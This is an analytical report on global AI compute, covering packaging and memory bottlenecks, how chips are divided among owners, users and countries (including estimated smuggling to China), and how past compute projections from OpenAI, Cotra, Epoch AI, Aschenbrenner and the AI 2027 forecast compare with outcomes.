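The researchers estimate logic supply by dividing the revenue that TSMC reports for each manufacturing process by an assumed price, such as $20,000 for a 3-nanometre wafer, and allowing for other manufacturers, which have roughly 10% of the market. For memory, they divide a supplier's HBM revenue by its estimated market share, which gives a world market of about $18 billion in 2024 and $35 billion in 2025. TSMC doesn't disclose its packaging capacity, so they estimate it by drawing a straight line between analysts' year-end figures.

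| Component | Share of 2025 supply used by the four designers | Room for more chips of the same mix |
|---|---|---|
| HBM | about 90% | 11% |
| CoWoS packaging | about 87% | 15% |
| Advanced logic | about 10% | tenfold |

Epoch AI concluded that packaging and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) were the main limits on AI chip production in 2025. The four chip designers could get more logic wafers by outbidding phone makers, and Apple alone probably used more of TSMC's 3-nanometre output than the four combined. Buying more packaging or HBM was much harder, because the designers already used nearly all of both.

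Packaging was the tighter limit at first. The four designers used 98% of packaging capacity in the last quarter of 2024 and 99% in the first quarter of 2025. TSMC then added capacity faster than they could fill it, and their share fell to 83–86% for the rest of the year. Their share of the world's high-bandwidth memory supply rose from roughly two-thirds in 2024 to 97% in the last quarter of 2025. New chips needed much more memory. Each Nvidia B300 has 288 gigabytes, compared with 80 in an H100.

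The memory percentages are weaker evidence of a shortage than the packaging ones. Epoch AI measures packaging against TSMC's capacity, so 99% means the production lines were full. It measures memory against HBM sales, so 97% means only that the four designers bought nearly all the HBM that was sold. The figure could have been the same even if memory factories had spare capacity. Better evidence of a memory shortage is that SK Hynix and Micron had sold out for the year.

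Chip production is also not always the main limit on new data centres. *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, identifies electric power as the most common constraint on AI companies in 2024 and 2025, and chips as the most common in 2026.

Memory was already in short supply, and in 2026 logic chips are too. CNAS reports that TSMC's 3-nanometre lines ran at about 70% of capacity in early 2025 but have been near or above 100% since late that year, with TSMC postponing maintenance to keep them running. New factories take two to four years to build. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) forecasts that the memory shortage will last through 2027, and the IEA expects it to last at least that long. The packaging shortage has eased but not ended. Analysts cut their forecasts of Google's 2026 chip output from four million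 to three million, reportedly because Google could not get enough packaging capacity.

The analysts' year-end figures for packaging also give a rough forecast of the ceiling. TSMC's packaging capacity averaged about 26,000 wafers a month in 2024 and 54,000 in 2025, and should average about 85,000 in 2026, 1.6 times the 2025 figure. If sales of compute keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the average wafer will have to carry about 1.6 times as much compute in 2026 as in 2025.

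The packaging ceiling is a better check on a chip count when the lines are fuller. In early 2025 even a modest overestimate of chip sales would have needed more packaging than TSMC had. Over the whole year there was more spare capacity, and Epoch AI's overestimate of Amazon's Trainium2 would have fit within it. Amazon's chips used about 7% of packaging capacity in 2025. The mistaken count would have raised that to about 13%, and the four designers' total to about 93%. Morgan Stanley's packaging-based forecast for Amazon alone was much more accurate, so the allocation to each company is a better guide than the total.

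Outside estimates of these allocations mostly agree with Epoch AI's. JP Morgan estimated Nvidia's packaging use at 192,000 wafers in 2024, compared with Epoch AI's 187,000. For AMD in 2025, JP Morgan estimated 52,000 and Epoch AI 55,000. The gap is wider for Google in 2025, at 96,000 wafers compared with 81,000, possibly because JP Morgan counted everything made for Broadcom, including chips for Meta. Analysts may share sources in Taiwan, so the agreement is weaker evidence than independent measurements would be.

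Component records can reveal chips that are missing from sales figures. According to Reuters, Nvidia held about 700,000 unsold H200s at the end of 2025, equal to about 3.5% of all compute sold by then. It had also written off an estimated 600,000 to 700,000 H20s after the United States restricted their export in April. All of these chips used packaging and memory, but estimates based on revenue miss them.

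The records can also point to buyers that publish no accounts. In the last quarter of 2024, about 36% of the world's HBM, worth about $2.65 billion, went to buyers other than the four designers. SemiAnalysis estimated that Samsung shipped about seven million stacks to Chinese companies that December, shortly before American export controls on HBM took effect. Huawei's Ascend 910B uses four stacks, so that shipment would have been enough for about 1.75 million chips. Epoch AI cautions that the 36% also includes errors in its model, and it trusts its yearly figures more than its quarterly ones.

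Only part of this check could be repeated from public records. TSMC reports its revenue by manufacturing process every quarter, so anyone can recalculate the supply of logic wafers, although AI chips still use a small share of them. Micron publishes estimates of the whole HBM market, and SK Hynix sometimes discloses what share of its memory revenue comes from HBM. The packaging figure fitted AI chips most closely in early 2025, but it has no public record, so anyone compiling an annual series would have to rely on analysts' estimates or persuade TSMC to publish its capacity.

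## Who owns the compute, who uses it and where it is

Sales figures and component records give a world total, but governments and companies often want that total broken down by owner, user or location. The same chip can count toward a different country in each breakdown. If an American cloud company installs 10,000 GB200s (about 25,000 H100e) in Malaysia and rents them to a French AI developer, the chips are American by ownership, French by use and Malaysian by location.

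According to *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (2025), a review of 775 data centres outside the United States, the host country, the operator's home country and the users' country can all claim jurisdiction over the same data centre. Whether a government can act on its claim, for example by restricting how the chips are used, depends on its enforcement power, the company's cooperation and existing agreements between states.

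Chips can change users without changing owners. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of SpaceX's Colossus 1 in Memphis and part of Colossus 2 for $1.25 billion a month, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). SpaceX still owns the chips, but use of about 280,000 H100e at Colossus 1 passed from its own AI lab to a competitor. Google, which owns more AI compute than any other company, also agreed to rent 110,000 GPUs from SpaceX starting in October.

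### Owners

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) divides Epoch's estimates of chip sales among buyers. It assigns all TPUs to Google, all Trainiums to Amazon and all Huawei chips to Chinese customers. Nvidia's chips, which make up about two-thirds of the compute, are harder to assign because Nvidia rarely names its customers.

For most of 2025, Nvidia attributed about half of its data centre revenue to "large cloud service providers", which Epoch AI takes to mean Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle. Epoch AI divides this revenue among them using analysts' estimates. Bloomberg's analysts attributed 19% of Nvidia's total revenue to Microsoft, and the research firm Omdia estimated that Microsoft bought 485,000 Nvidia AI chips in 2024, more than twice as many as Meta.

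The researchers found no analyst figures for 2025 as good as those for 2024, so they adjusted the 2024 shares to fit Nvidia's disclosures and the companies' capital spending.

| Company | Share of Nvidia's data centre revenue, 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 21% | 21% |
| Meta | 11% | 13% |
| Amazon | 8% | 9% |
| Google | 8% | 9% |
| Oracle | about 5% | 7–8% |

The estimate of Meta's share rises from 11% to 13% because, at 11%, Nvidia's chips would have made up a smaller part of Meta's capital spending in 2025 than in 2024. That is implausible for a company that was rapidly increasing its AI spending. At 13%, the chips' part of the spending rises slightly.

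Epoch AI estimates that the five hyperscalers in the table owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google had about 5 million H100e, a quarter of the world total, with nearly 4 million of that from TPUs. Meta had about 2.3 million. By subtraction, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle together had about 7 million. Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world total.

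That leaves about 24% for everyone else. The most important are probably the "neoclouds", newer cloud companies that specialise in AI, such as CoreWeave. Epoch AI's *FAQ* also lists research laboratories, businesses that buy their own chips, and "sovereign AI" projects, which are investments backed by governments outside the United States. Sovereign projects accounted for about 15% of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025, but companies appear to own most of the chips.

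The combined share of the five hyperscalers is more reliable than any one company's share, because Nvidia's disclosures limit how much the whole group can have bought. One percentage point of Nvidia's sales is about 130,000 H100e. If Epoch AI has credited Amazon with three points that belong to Google, about 400,000 H100e are assigned to the wrong company, but the combined share of 71% does not change. Epoch AI treats the two companies alike for 2025 because it lacks better evidence, although both were expanding their own chip programmes and could have reduced their Nvidia purchases by different amounts.

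Oracle's share is less certain, since the 2024 figure comes from a single firm's estimate and the 2025 figure depends heavily on Oracle's capital spending. The split of AMD's chips extends 2024 estimates that assigned most of them to Meta and Microsoft. The simple rule for TPUs is becoming less accurate now that Anthropic buys some directly.

A bookkeeping error had a larger effect than any of these assumptions. Epoch AI had counted Oracle's Nvidia chips twice by failing to subtract them from the "Other" category. Its correction on 15 April 2026 removed about 1 million H100e, or 5% of the total. An earlier summary had put the hyperscalers' share at about two-thirds, up from about 60% at the start of 2024. Adding the double-counted chips back to the total would lower the 71% share to about 68%, so the error probably explains most of the difference between the two estimates.

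Epoch AI also defines ownership informally. It assigns all of a data centre's chips to the technology company that runs the site, even if outside investors own part of it through a joint venture. It assigns rented chips to the cloud company that rents them out. Microsoft rents some capacity from neoclouds and rents it on to its own customers, so the hyperscalers control somewhat more compute than they own.

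### Users

OpenAI and Anthropic own almost none of the chips they use, and the AI labs inside Google and Meta get only part of their parent companies' compute. Epoch AI therefore estimates use separately from ownership, for five American developers. It counts all chips available to a developer as used, including rented chips that sit idle.

OpenAI is the only one of the five that has published its capacity over several years. It had 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Converting gigawatts into H100e depends on what OpenAI counted. The researchers think there is a 90% chance that it meant IT power and a 10% chance that it included cooling and other overheads. If it included overheads, the fleet would have been only a little over 1 million H100e.

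The next step is to estimate the mix of chips, assuming that OpenAI's purchases of cloud capacity followed Nvidia's sales after a delay of half a quarter to two quarters for installation.

| Chip | IT power per chip | H100e per chip | H100e per megawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200 | 1,453 watts | 1 | 688 |
| GB200 | 2,090 watts | 2.53 | 1,211 |

At the end of 2025, the model's fleet had about 1.5 of the older chips for every GB200, or 945 H100e per megawatt. At 1,900 megawatts, that is about 1.8 million H100e. The published median is slightly lower, at 1.74 million (90% interval 1.25 to 2.19 million), partly because the full model includes some A100s, which do less work per watt. A longer installation delay would also lower the figure, because fewer Blackwell chips would have been running by the end of the year.

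The researchers checked this estimate against OpenAI's spending. OpenAI reportedly spent $16.3 billion on cloud computing in 2025, which at the rental prices of the time would pay for about 1.64 million H100e by the end of the year. For the end of 2024, the two methods agree less well, giving 506,000 H100e from spending and 384,000 from power, though their intervals overlap. In Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI's compute grows about 17-fold in two years. Its power grows only 9.5-fold, and more efficient chips account for the rest.

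Google has published much less about DeepMind, its AI lab. The researchers start with the 5 million H100e that Google owned and assume that 69% were running at the end of 2025, which leaves 3.42 million. They then estimate DeepMind's share:

DeepMind's share = cloud share × DeepMind's part of the cloud half + internal share × DeepMind's part of the internal half

The cloud share is fairly certain, because Alphabet's chief financial officer said that about half of the company's machine learning compute went to Google Cloud. DeepMind's part of that half is the compute used to serve its Gemini models to business customers. Epoch AI's middle guess for this part is 35%, with a range of 20% to 60%. For the internal half, which also runs advertising, search and maps, its middle guess is 57%, with a range of 40% to 80%. Together, the middle guesses put DeepMind's overall share at 46%, or 1.58 million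 H100e.

These two guesses account for most of the uncertainty. DeepMind's share is 30%, or 1.0 million H100e, if both are at the bottom of their ranges, and 70%, or 2.4 million, if both are at the top. The published interval is 1.01 to 2.55 million.

Some evidence supports a middle estimate. Alphabet reported $16.8 billion of expenses in 2025 under a heading that mostly covers shared AI research, while OpenAI's research and development cost about $19 billion. OpenAI had roughly 900,000 H100e working on research, and Google pays less for each unit of compute, so DeepMind's research could well have used a similar amount. However, SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepMind's training took about 40% of all Google's compute, which fits badly. With half going to the cloud business, that would leave only 10% for advertising, search and the consumer version of Gemini.

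| Developer, end of 2025 | Median, million H100e | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 |
| SpaceXAI | 0.64 | 0.59–0.79 |

The Anthropic estimate starts from a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts of capacity, about three-quarters of OpenAI's. OpenAI had a motive to understate a rival's capacity. Anthropic's reported cloud spending was only 42% of OpenAI's, but much of Anthropic's growth may have come late in the year and its chips may have been cheaper. Amazon's two large campuses for Anthropic held 500,000 to 700,000 H100e, and Anthropic rented many other chips from Amazon and Google, so a total above 1 million H100e is reasonable.

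Epoch AI's estimates also treat similar arrangements differently for Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic pays for the chips that Amazon, Google and Microsoft use to offer its models to their own customers, so Epoch AI counts them as Anthropic's. They make up roughly 10% of Anthropic's compute. Microsoft paid for the chips it used to offer OpenAI's models to its own customers, so Epoch AI leaves them out of OpenAI's estimate. Including them could raise that estimate by up to about 25%.

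The five medians add up to about 6.1 million H100e. That is 38% of the 16 million H100e running worldwide at the end of 2025, if chips take one quarter to install. If they take two quarters, the five developers' share is about 47%. The world total and the estimates for Google and Meta are all lower in that case, because Epoch AI derives them from chips sold. This agrees with Epoch AI's May 2026 conclusion that the five probably used less than half of the world's running compute and OpenAI alone used 10% to 15%.

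Much of the rest probably serves recommendation systems, the models that choose which posts and advertisements people see. In mid-2025, industry analysts estimated that these systems used 50% to 60% of Meta's GPUs. Some also goes to smaller AI developers, companies that run open models, and work on images, video, biology and robotics.

### Countries

The OECD's 2023 blueprint for national AI compute suggested that governments plan for capacity, effectiveness (whether people have the skills and access to use the compute) and resilience (security, sovereignty and sustainability). The OECD also reviewed the indicators and proxies that a country could use to measure its capacity.

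Two years later, the OECD's *Measuring domestic public cloud compute availability for artificial intelligence* proposed a way to measure one part of that capacity, the public clouds that rent computing to any customer. The unit is the cloud region, a cluster of linked data centres that a provider offers as one location. Researchers check the providers' websites and customer interfaces to see which AI chips each region offers, then count the regions in each country. According to the OECD's *The geography of AI compute*, the method covers nine providers that together receive over 70% of global public cloud spending. OODA Loop's *From Cloud to Country* lists them as Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Alibaba, Tencent, Huawei and the European firms OVH, Hetzner and Exoscale.

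A 2023 pilot covering six cloud providers found 187 cloud regions in 39 economies. Thirteen OECD countries had chips suitable for training advanced models, and four more had chips suitable only for running them. The other 21 members had no AI chips in any of the regions counted. When the researchers counted nine providers, they found 225 regions, according to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*. Of these, 132 regions in 33 countries had AI chips, and 24 of those countries had chips suitable for training. The United States and China had nearly half of the regions with AI chips.

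These counts don't measure the quantity of compute, because cloud companies do not publish how many chips each region has. A region with a few hundred A100s and a region with 100,000 B300s each count as one. The OECD has since automated the method and moved to a smaller unit, the availability zone, which may contain one data centre or several. It sorts chips into four tiers, from those that can train models to those that cannot do AI work, and gives each zone the tier of its best chip. The A100 and the B300 are both in the top tier, although the B300 is several times as fast.

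The method also leaves out companies that do not run public clouds. Meta owned about 10% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, but the count includes none of it. It also excludes Colossus 2, the largest known AI site in the world. A region count is more useful for the narrower question of whether a business or university can rent a suitable chip in its own country. The OECD hopes to add data on energy use and data centre capacity, which would bring the series closer to measuring quantity.

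*Compute*, a chapter of the World Bank's 2025 report on digital progress, gives each income group's share of co-location capacity, measured in megawatts. The owner of a co-location data centre provides space, power and cooling to tenants, who bring their own servers. These figures do not measure the quantity of AI chips.

| Countries, June 2025 | Share of co-location capacity |
|---|---|
| High-income | 77% |
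| Upper-middle-income | 18% |
| Lower-middle-income | 5% |
| Low-income | less than 0.1% |

Low-income countries have 9% of the world's people. The World Bank calls its own comparison only indicative. The data come from the research firm TeleGeography and cover co-location buildings, which hold all kinds of servers. They omit the campuses that hyperscalers build for themselves, which hold many of the newest AI chips.

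AI compute is probably more concentrated in rich countries than co-location capacity is. High-income countries had 97% of the computing capacity in the Top500 list of supercomputers. Low- and middle-income countries other than China had 16% of co-location capacity but only 1% of supercomputing capacity. AI chips are expensive and specialised, as supercomputers are, so they are probably distributed more like supercomputers. The list understates China's share, though, because Chinese organisations have stopped submitting systems.

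Epoch AI measures location more directly, with a database of AI chip imports launched in October 2026. Nearly all advanced AI chips are packaged in Taiwan, so customs records show where many of them went next. Epoch AI adds an estimate of China's own production. On this basis, its *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72% of the AI compute supplied since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. The weaknesses of customs data apply here too.

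### The United States and China

| Measure | Date | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership of AI compute | End of 2025 | More than 71% | Just over 5% |
| Location of AI compute, from customs records | 2022 to mid-2026 | 72% | About 10% |
| Location of known AI supercomputers | March 2025 | About 75% | About 15% |
| Top500 supercomputing capacity | June 2025 | About 50% | 2% |
| Co-location capacity | June 2025 | Nearly 40% | 7% |
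| Nvidia's revenue | Year to January 2025 | Nearly 50% | 13% |

The matching American shares for ownership and location cover different dates. Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter, gives yearly figures from Epoch AI's import data. The United States received 60% to 63% of new AI compute each year from 2022 to 2024, 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026. Weighted by Epoch AI's sales estimates, these shares average 72% over the whole period, which matches the headline figure, and 68% up to the end of 2025.

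The American-owned share of the world's compute at that date was higher than the hyperscalers' 71%. SpaceX had almost 3% and CoreWeave probably had more, which brings the total to at least 76%. That is about 8 percentage points, or 1.6 million H100e, above the share located in the United States. The difference would consist of American-owned chips in other countries, minus foreign-owned chips in the United States. Either share could be wrong by several points, so the size of the difference is very uncertain. One would expect the American-owned share to be the larger of the two, because American hyperscalers often build data centres abroad.

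For China, the largest difference comes from smuggling. The 5% includes only chips that Chinese companies bought legally or that Huawei made. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought in another 660,000 H100e through 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Court cases and press investigations alone account for nearly 300,000, which the researchers put at about a quarter of China's other compute, implying that the other compute was about 1.2 million H100e. Including the smuggled chips raises China's share at the end of 2025 from about 6% to 9%, with a range of 7% to 14% across the interval.

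The choice of unit matters more for China than for the United States. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026) reports that China had about 18% of the world's AI chips by number but only about 10% of the computing power. The average chip in China was therefore about half as powerful as the average chip elsewhere, partly because of export rules. An H20 cost about $12,200 in 2024 and provided about 0.15 H100e, so Chinese buyers paid roughly $81,000 per H100e, nearly three times the price of an actual H100. This helps explain why China accounted for 13% of Nvidia's revenue but a much smaller share of the compute.

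The count by use could be higher still, because Chinese companies also rent chips in other countries. Neither Epoch AI's ownership figures nor its smuggling estimate includes those chips, and its data on users cover only American developers. ChinaTalk's estimate of 2.8 million H100e includes chips that Chinese companies use remotely. That would be 14% of the compute sold by the end of 2025, or 9% of the mid-2026 stock, but the estimate depends on a guess about how many chips are busy. Its author argues that the US government cannot know how much compute Chinese companies rent abroad unless it requires cloud providers to identify their customers.

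## AI researchers' compute projections checked against outcomes

AI researchers have published projections of compute since 2018, and enough target dates have passed to compare the projections with what happened. Most of them cover the computation used to train the largest single model, and only the most recent covers the world's stock of chips. The two quantities can grow at different rates, because a developer can train a bigger model by using its existing chips for longer, and the owners of new chips may use them for something other than training.

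### How to score a projection

A projection of steady growth has a starting level *S* and an annual growth factor *g*, so after *t* years the projected amount is *S* × *gᵗ*. If the true values were *S*₀ and *g*₀, then

projected / actual = (*S* / *S*₀) × (*g* / *g*₀)ᵗ

An error in a projection's starting level stays the same in percentage terms, while an error in its growth rate compounds. A projection that starts 20% too high but has the right growth rate will still be 20% too high in ten years. One that starts at the right level but assumes compute multiplies by 2.25 each year, when the true figure is 2.5, will be 10% too low after one year and 41% too low after five.

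The formula uses a ratio because a difference would mean little. One million H100e was more than half of the world's stock at the end of 2023 and about 3% of it in mid-2026. But even ratios are hard to judge without knowing how fast the quantity is growing, so it helps to convert them into time:

error in months = 12 × ln(ratio) / ln *g*₀

If AI compute grows 2.5 times a year, a projection that is half the true figure is about nine months behind. The same error in a forecast of world electricity demand, which grows about 3% a year, would put the forecast 23 years behind.

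The outcomes used to check these projections are also estimates. Epoch AI's model of Nvidia's sales differed from Nvidia's own count by 8% in H100e, so if two projections of the world's stock both come within about 10% of Epoch AI's figure, no one can currently show which is more accurate.

### OpenAI's trend of 2018

In 2018 OpenAI estimated how much computation researchers had used to train well-known AI systems since 2012, using two methods described in *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*. Where a paper gave enough detail, OpenAI counted the operations needed for each training example and multiplied by the number of examples. Otherwise it multiplied the number of chips by their peak speed and the training time, assuming the chips ran at a third of that speed. For AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, the two methods gave 4.7 × 10¹⁷ and 5.0 × 10¹⁷ FLOP.

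The largest system in the data, DeepMind's 2017 Go program AlphaGo Zero, had used 300,000 times as much, or about 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP. The trend through the data rose roughly tenfold a year, doubling every 3.4 months. OpenAI thought the trend could last for several more years and that it would be a mistake to be confident of an early end, but it stopped short of a firm forecast, warning that past trends could not show how long the growth would last.

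The tenfold annual growth in training compute had already stopped. GPT-3, the largest model of mid-2020, took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP to train, according to Epoch AI. That was only twice as much as AlphaGo Zero, whereas tenfold annual growth would have produced a model trained with 200 times as much compute as GPT-3. By March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4, the trend line had reached 3.9 × 10²⁸ FLOP, about 1,900 times the roughly 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP that GPT-4 took.

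The scoring formula divides this error into two parts. Epoch AI later found that the compute used for the largest models grew by a factor of about 4.2 a year after 2018. Working back from GPT-4 at that rate gives about 9 × 10²¹ FLOP for October 2017, so AlphaGo Zero used about 17 times as much compute as the later trend implies. The wrong growth rate accounts for the remaining factor of about 110. Epoch AI leaves AlphaGo Zero out of its preferred trend because the program was unusual in using most of its training compute to generate data by playing games against itself.

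Growth was fast before 2018 because researchers started with very little hardware. Between 2012 and 2014 most of them used one to eight GPUs, and by 2016 they were using up to a hundred. Epoch AI tentatively suggests that growth then slowed because training runs above about 10²² FLOP needed large dedicated clusters, which take time and money to build.

The cost alone should have raised doubts. Within two months, Carey (2018) warned in *Interpreting AI compute trends* that experiments growing so fast would soon become unaffordable. OpenAI estimated that the hardware for the largest runs cost several million dollars. If chips became 30% more cost-effective each year, tenfold annual growth in compute would have required spending to grow 7.7-fold a year, unless runs became longer. At that rate, the hardware for one training run would have risen from $5 million in 2018 to about $135 billion in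 2023. Nvidia's entire data centre revenue was $47.5 billion in the fiscal year that covered most of 2023.

### Cotra's biological anchors

In 2020, Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, forecast when developers could afford to train an AI as capable as a person. She estimated how much computation this would take from several comparisons with biology, such as the computing power of the human brain, which she called anchors. She then projected how quickly the affordable amount would grow by combining growth in spending, growth in the compute a dollar buys, and improvements in software, which let developers train an equally good model with less computation. The product of the three is known as effective compute.

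Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reviews how the forecast turned out, using John Crox's 2025 comparison of Epoch AI's data with Tom Davidson's later version of Cotra's model. Effective compute had grown 10.7-fold a year, while Cotra and Davidson had expected 3.6-fold. Software efficiency had improved about threefold a year, compared with the 30% they had expected. Dividing 3.6 by 1.3 gives the growth they expected in compute itself, 2.8-fold a year.

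| Growth per year | Projected | Actual | Size of the gap after five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute for the largest training run | 2.8× | 3.6× | 3.5-fold |
| Software efficiency | 1.3× | 3.0× | 65-fold |
| Effective compute | 3.6× | 10.7× | 230-fold |

The projections of spending and of chips' price-performance were therefore good. Even the 3.5-fold gap, equal to about a year of growth, overstates their error, because part of it came from developers training for longer, which the model did not include. Cotra had largely anticipated the boom in data centre construction two years before ChatGPT.

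The software error had a much larger effect. Cotra relied mainly on a study by Hernandez and Brown, who retrained six image classifiers released between 2012 and 2019. The newest needed 44 times less computation than AlexNet to reach the same accuracy, so the requirement halved about every 16 months. Cotra expected slower progress towards a general AI, because researchers can't directly optimise a task that no system can yet do. Her projection of 30% a year corresponds to a halving time of 32 months, but the actual halving time was less than eight months.

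So she adjusted the evidence in the wrong direction, but even the unadjusted 16 months would have left software efficiency 18 times too low after five years. Matching AlexNet was an easy task by 2019, and later research found that the measured speed of software progress can vary tenfold with the difficulty of the task. The figure of 3 times a year is therefore also less certain than any estimate of chip sales.

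Cotra had said that she spent less time on software than on any other major part of the model. Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, later criticised the model for using single values for such quantities instead of ranges, which would have shown how much depended on them. Effective compute grew as much in five years as it would have in more than nine at the projected rate. When Crox put Epoch AI's growth rates into Davidson's model, the model's projected date for human-level AI moved from 2043 to 2030.

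### Epoch AI's projection of 2022

Two years after Cotra's report, Epoch AI projected the training compute of the largest model without breaking it down into spending and prices. Its researchers had found that training compute doubled about every 20 months before deep learning and about every six months afterwards. They assumed that growth would gradually return to the slower rate, because spending cannot grow faster than the economy forever, and used three scenarios for when this would happen.

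| Scenario | Years until the trend reverts | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Little improvement in chips' cost-effectiveness | about 8 | 75% |
| Moderate improvement | about 12 | 20% |
| Fast improvement | about 18 | 5% |

A simulation then drew a random growth rate and reversion date, calculated the path, and repeated this 10,000 times. The median for 2025 was 7.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, with an interval of 2.1 × 10²⁵ to 1.4 × 10²⁶.

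xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, had the largest known training run, which Epoch AI estimates at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That is six times the projected median and more than three times the top of the interval. Since 2020 the compute of the largest runs has grown about fivefold a year, so the projection was about 14 months behind. The table of projections gives only the year. If the projection was for the start of 2025, the fair comparison is with about 2.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is still above the interval.

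Part of the error came from the growth rate. The formula starts slowing the trend immediately, so with the most likely reversion date it gives growth of about 3.7x a year up to 2025. Three years of growth at 3.7x instead of 5x makes the result about 2.5 times too low.

The interval was too narrow on the upper side for a different reason. It extends 3.7-fold below the median but only 1.7-fold above it, because the simulated trend could slow down but had little room to speed up. Each simulated path was also a smooth curve, whereas real models scatter widely around any trend, and the largest model is by definition near the top of the scatter. The researchers had called their numbers "projections, not predictions" and said they did not expect them to be particularly accurate.

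In 2024 Epoch AI projected training compute forward from GPT-3 at a growth rate of 4 to 5 times a year. This gave 1 to 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4's release date and 4 to 8 × 10²⁵ for that of Google's Gemini Ultra. Epoch AI's estimates for the two models are 2 × 10²⁵ and 5 × 10²⁵. The match is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers had calculated the growth rate from data that included both models.

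The same article also gives the growth rates that a forecaster could have calculated in June 2020. Training compute had grown by a factor of 3.2 a year for notable models and 6.9 a year for the largest models. Extrapolating those rates gives between 8 × 10²⁴ and 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4. The true figure is near the middle of that range, but the top of the range is almost nine times the bottom for a date less than three years ahead.

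### Aschenbrenner's essays of 2024

In *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays published in June 2024, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner projected that the compute used to train the largest models would keep growing about 3.2 times (half an order of magnitude) a year, and that software would improve at the same rate. He expected the largest training cluster to grow from about 100,000 H100 equivalents in 2024 to a million in 2026.

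If training compute grew 3.2 times a year from GPT-4, it would reach 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP in July 2025. Grok 4 used 1.6 times that, a difference of three to four months. His rate of software progress is close to the 3 times a year in Crox's comparison and far from Cotra's 30%, though he had four more years of evidence than she did.

A June 2025 audit of the essays found that most of their figures were on track but that the largest clusters were smaller than projected. The essays' trend implied about 300,000 H100 equivalents by then, while the largest training jobs that companies had confirmed used 100,000 to 150,000 chips. The newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic also seemed to have used a third to a half of the compute that the trend implied.

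The cluster projection looks more accurate when checked against Epoch AI's records of data centre sites. In those records, the largest site reached 300,000 H100e on 23 June 2025, exactly as Aschenbrenner's line implied. The capacity of the largest site passed one million H100e in 2026, as he had expected, and its growth of 3.3 times a year is close to his 3.2.

The audit and the site records can both be right because they measure different things. Epoch AI counts all the chips on a campus, while the audit looked for chips working together on one training job. Aschenbrenner was describing training clusters, and the site records show only that the hardware arrived on time, not that anyone used all of it to train one model.

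Aschenbrenner also estimated 2024 production at 5 to 10 million AI chips. The rows in Epoch AI's sales table add up to about 8 million. This is a weak test of his foresight, since the range is wide and the year was almost half over when he published.

### The AI 2027 compute forecast

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over much of AI research during 2027. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), which covers the scenario's hardware, projected that the world's stock of AI chips would grow from 10 million H100e in March 2025 to 100 million by the end of 2027, or about 2.25 times a year. Unlike the earlier projections, this one covers all AI chips.

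Dean calculated the growth rate, 2.23 times a year, by multiplying two others. He expected the computing power of a given area of silicon to keep growing at its historical rate of 1.35 times a year, and the area of silicon used for AI chips to grow 1.65 times a year, limited by advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory. For the second rate, he assumed that packaging and memory capacity would each double every year, then divided by 1.2 because newer chips are harder to make. Epoch AI had found a similar rate, 2.3 times a year, for Nvidia's chips since 2019.

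#### Checking the starting point

Epoch AI's January 2026 table gives about 9.6 million H100e sold by the end of March 2025, 4% below Dean's 10 million, but the two use slightly different definitions. Dean measured chips by total processing performance (TPP), the unit in US export rules. He counted only chips with a TPP of at least 4,000, about a quarter of an H100's, and at least 4 units of TPP per square millimetre of silicon. Epoch AI uses peak 8-bit speed and has no minimum.

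Epoch AI's figure includes about 0.9 million H100e of chips that Dean's rule excludes, mainly Nvidia's H20, Google's TPU v5e and Amazon's first Trainium. Under his definition the figure would be about 8.7 million, which makes his starting point 15% too high. That difference equals less than two months of growth at the 2025 pace.

The definitions could differ more for later chips. Dean compared 16-bit speeds and so counted a Blackwell chip as 2.5 H100s, as Epoch AI does. Under a strict reading of TPP, Blackwell Ultra would count as 3.8 H100s because of its fast 4-bit arithmetic. Blackwell and Blackwell Ultra together made up half of the world's 8-bit speed in mid-2026, so the strict reading would raise the total for that date by at most 25%.

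Dean's close starting figure was partly luck. He had estimated the stock at 4 million H100e at the end of 2023, about twice the total in Epoch AI's sales data, even with Nvidia's older chips added. His estimate of Nvidia's 2023 sales, 1.2 million H100e, was close to Epoch AI's 1.1 million. But he assumed that Nvidia had only 60% of the market, mostly because of Google's TPUs, for which Epoch AI's later estimate was much smaller. The error shrank as the stock grew.

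#### Checking the growth

| Date | Dean's projection, million H100e | Epoch AI's estimate, million H100e |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 8.5 | 6.9 |
| March 2025 | 10 | 9.6 |
| End of 2025 | 18 | 20.2 |
| Mid-2026 | 27 | about 31 |
| End of 2026 | 40 | |
| End of 2027 | 100 | |

Dean gave year-end figures, so the 27 million for mid-2026 is interpolated. The projection was 10% to 15% too low at both of the later dates, which put it about two months behind the outcomes.

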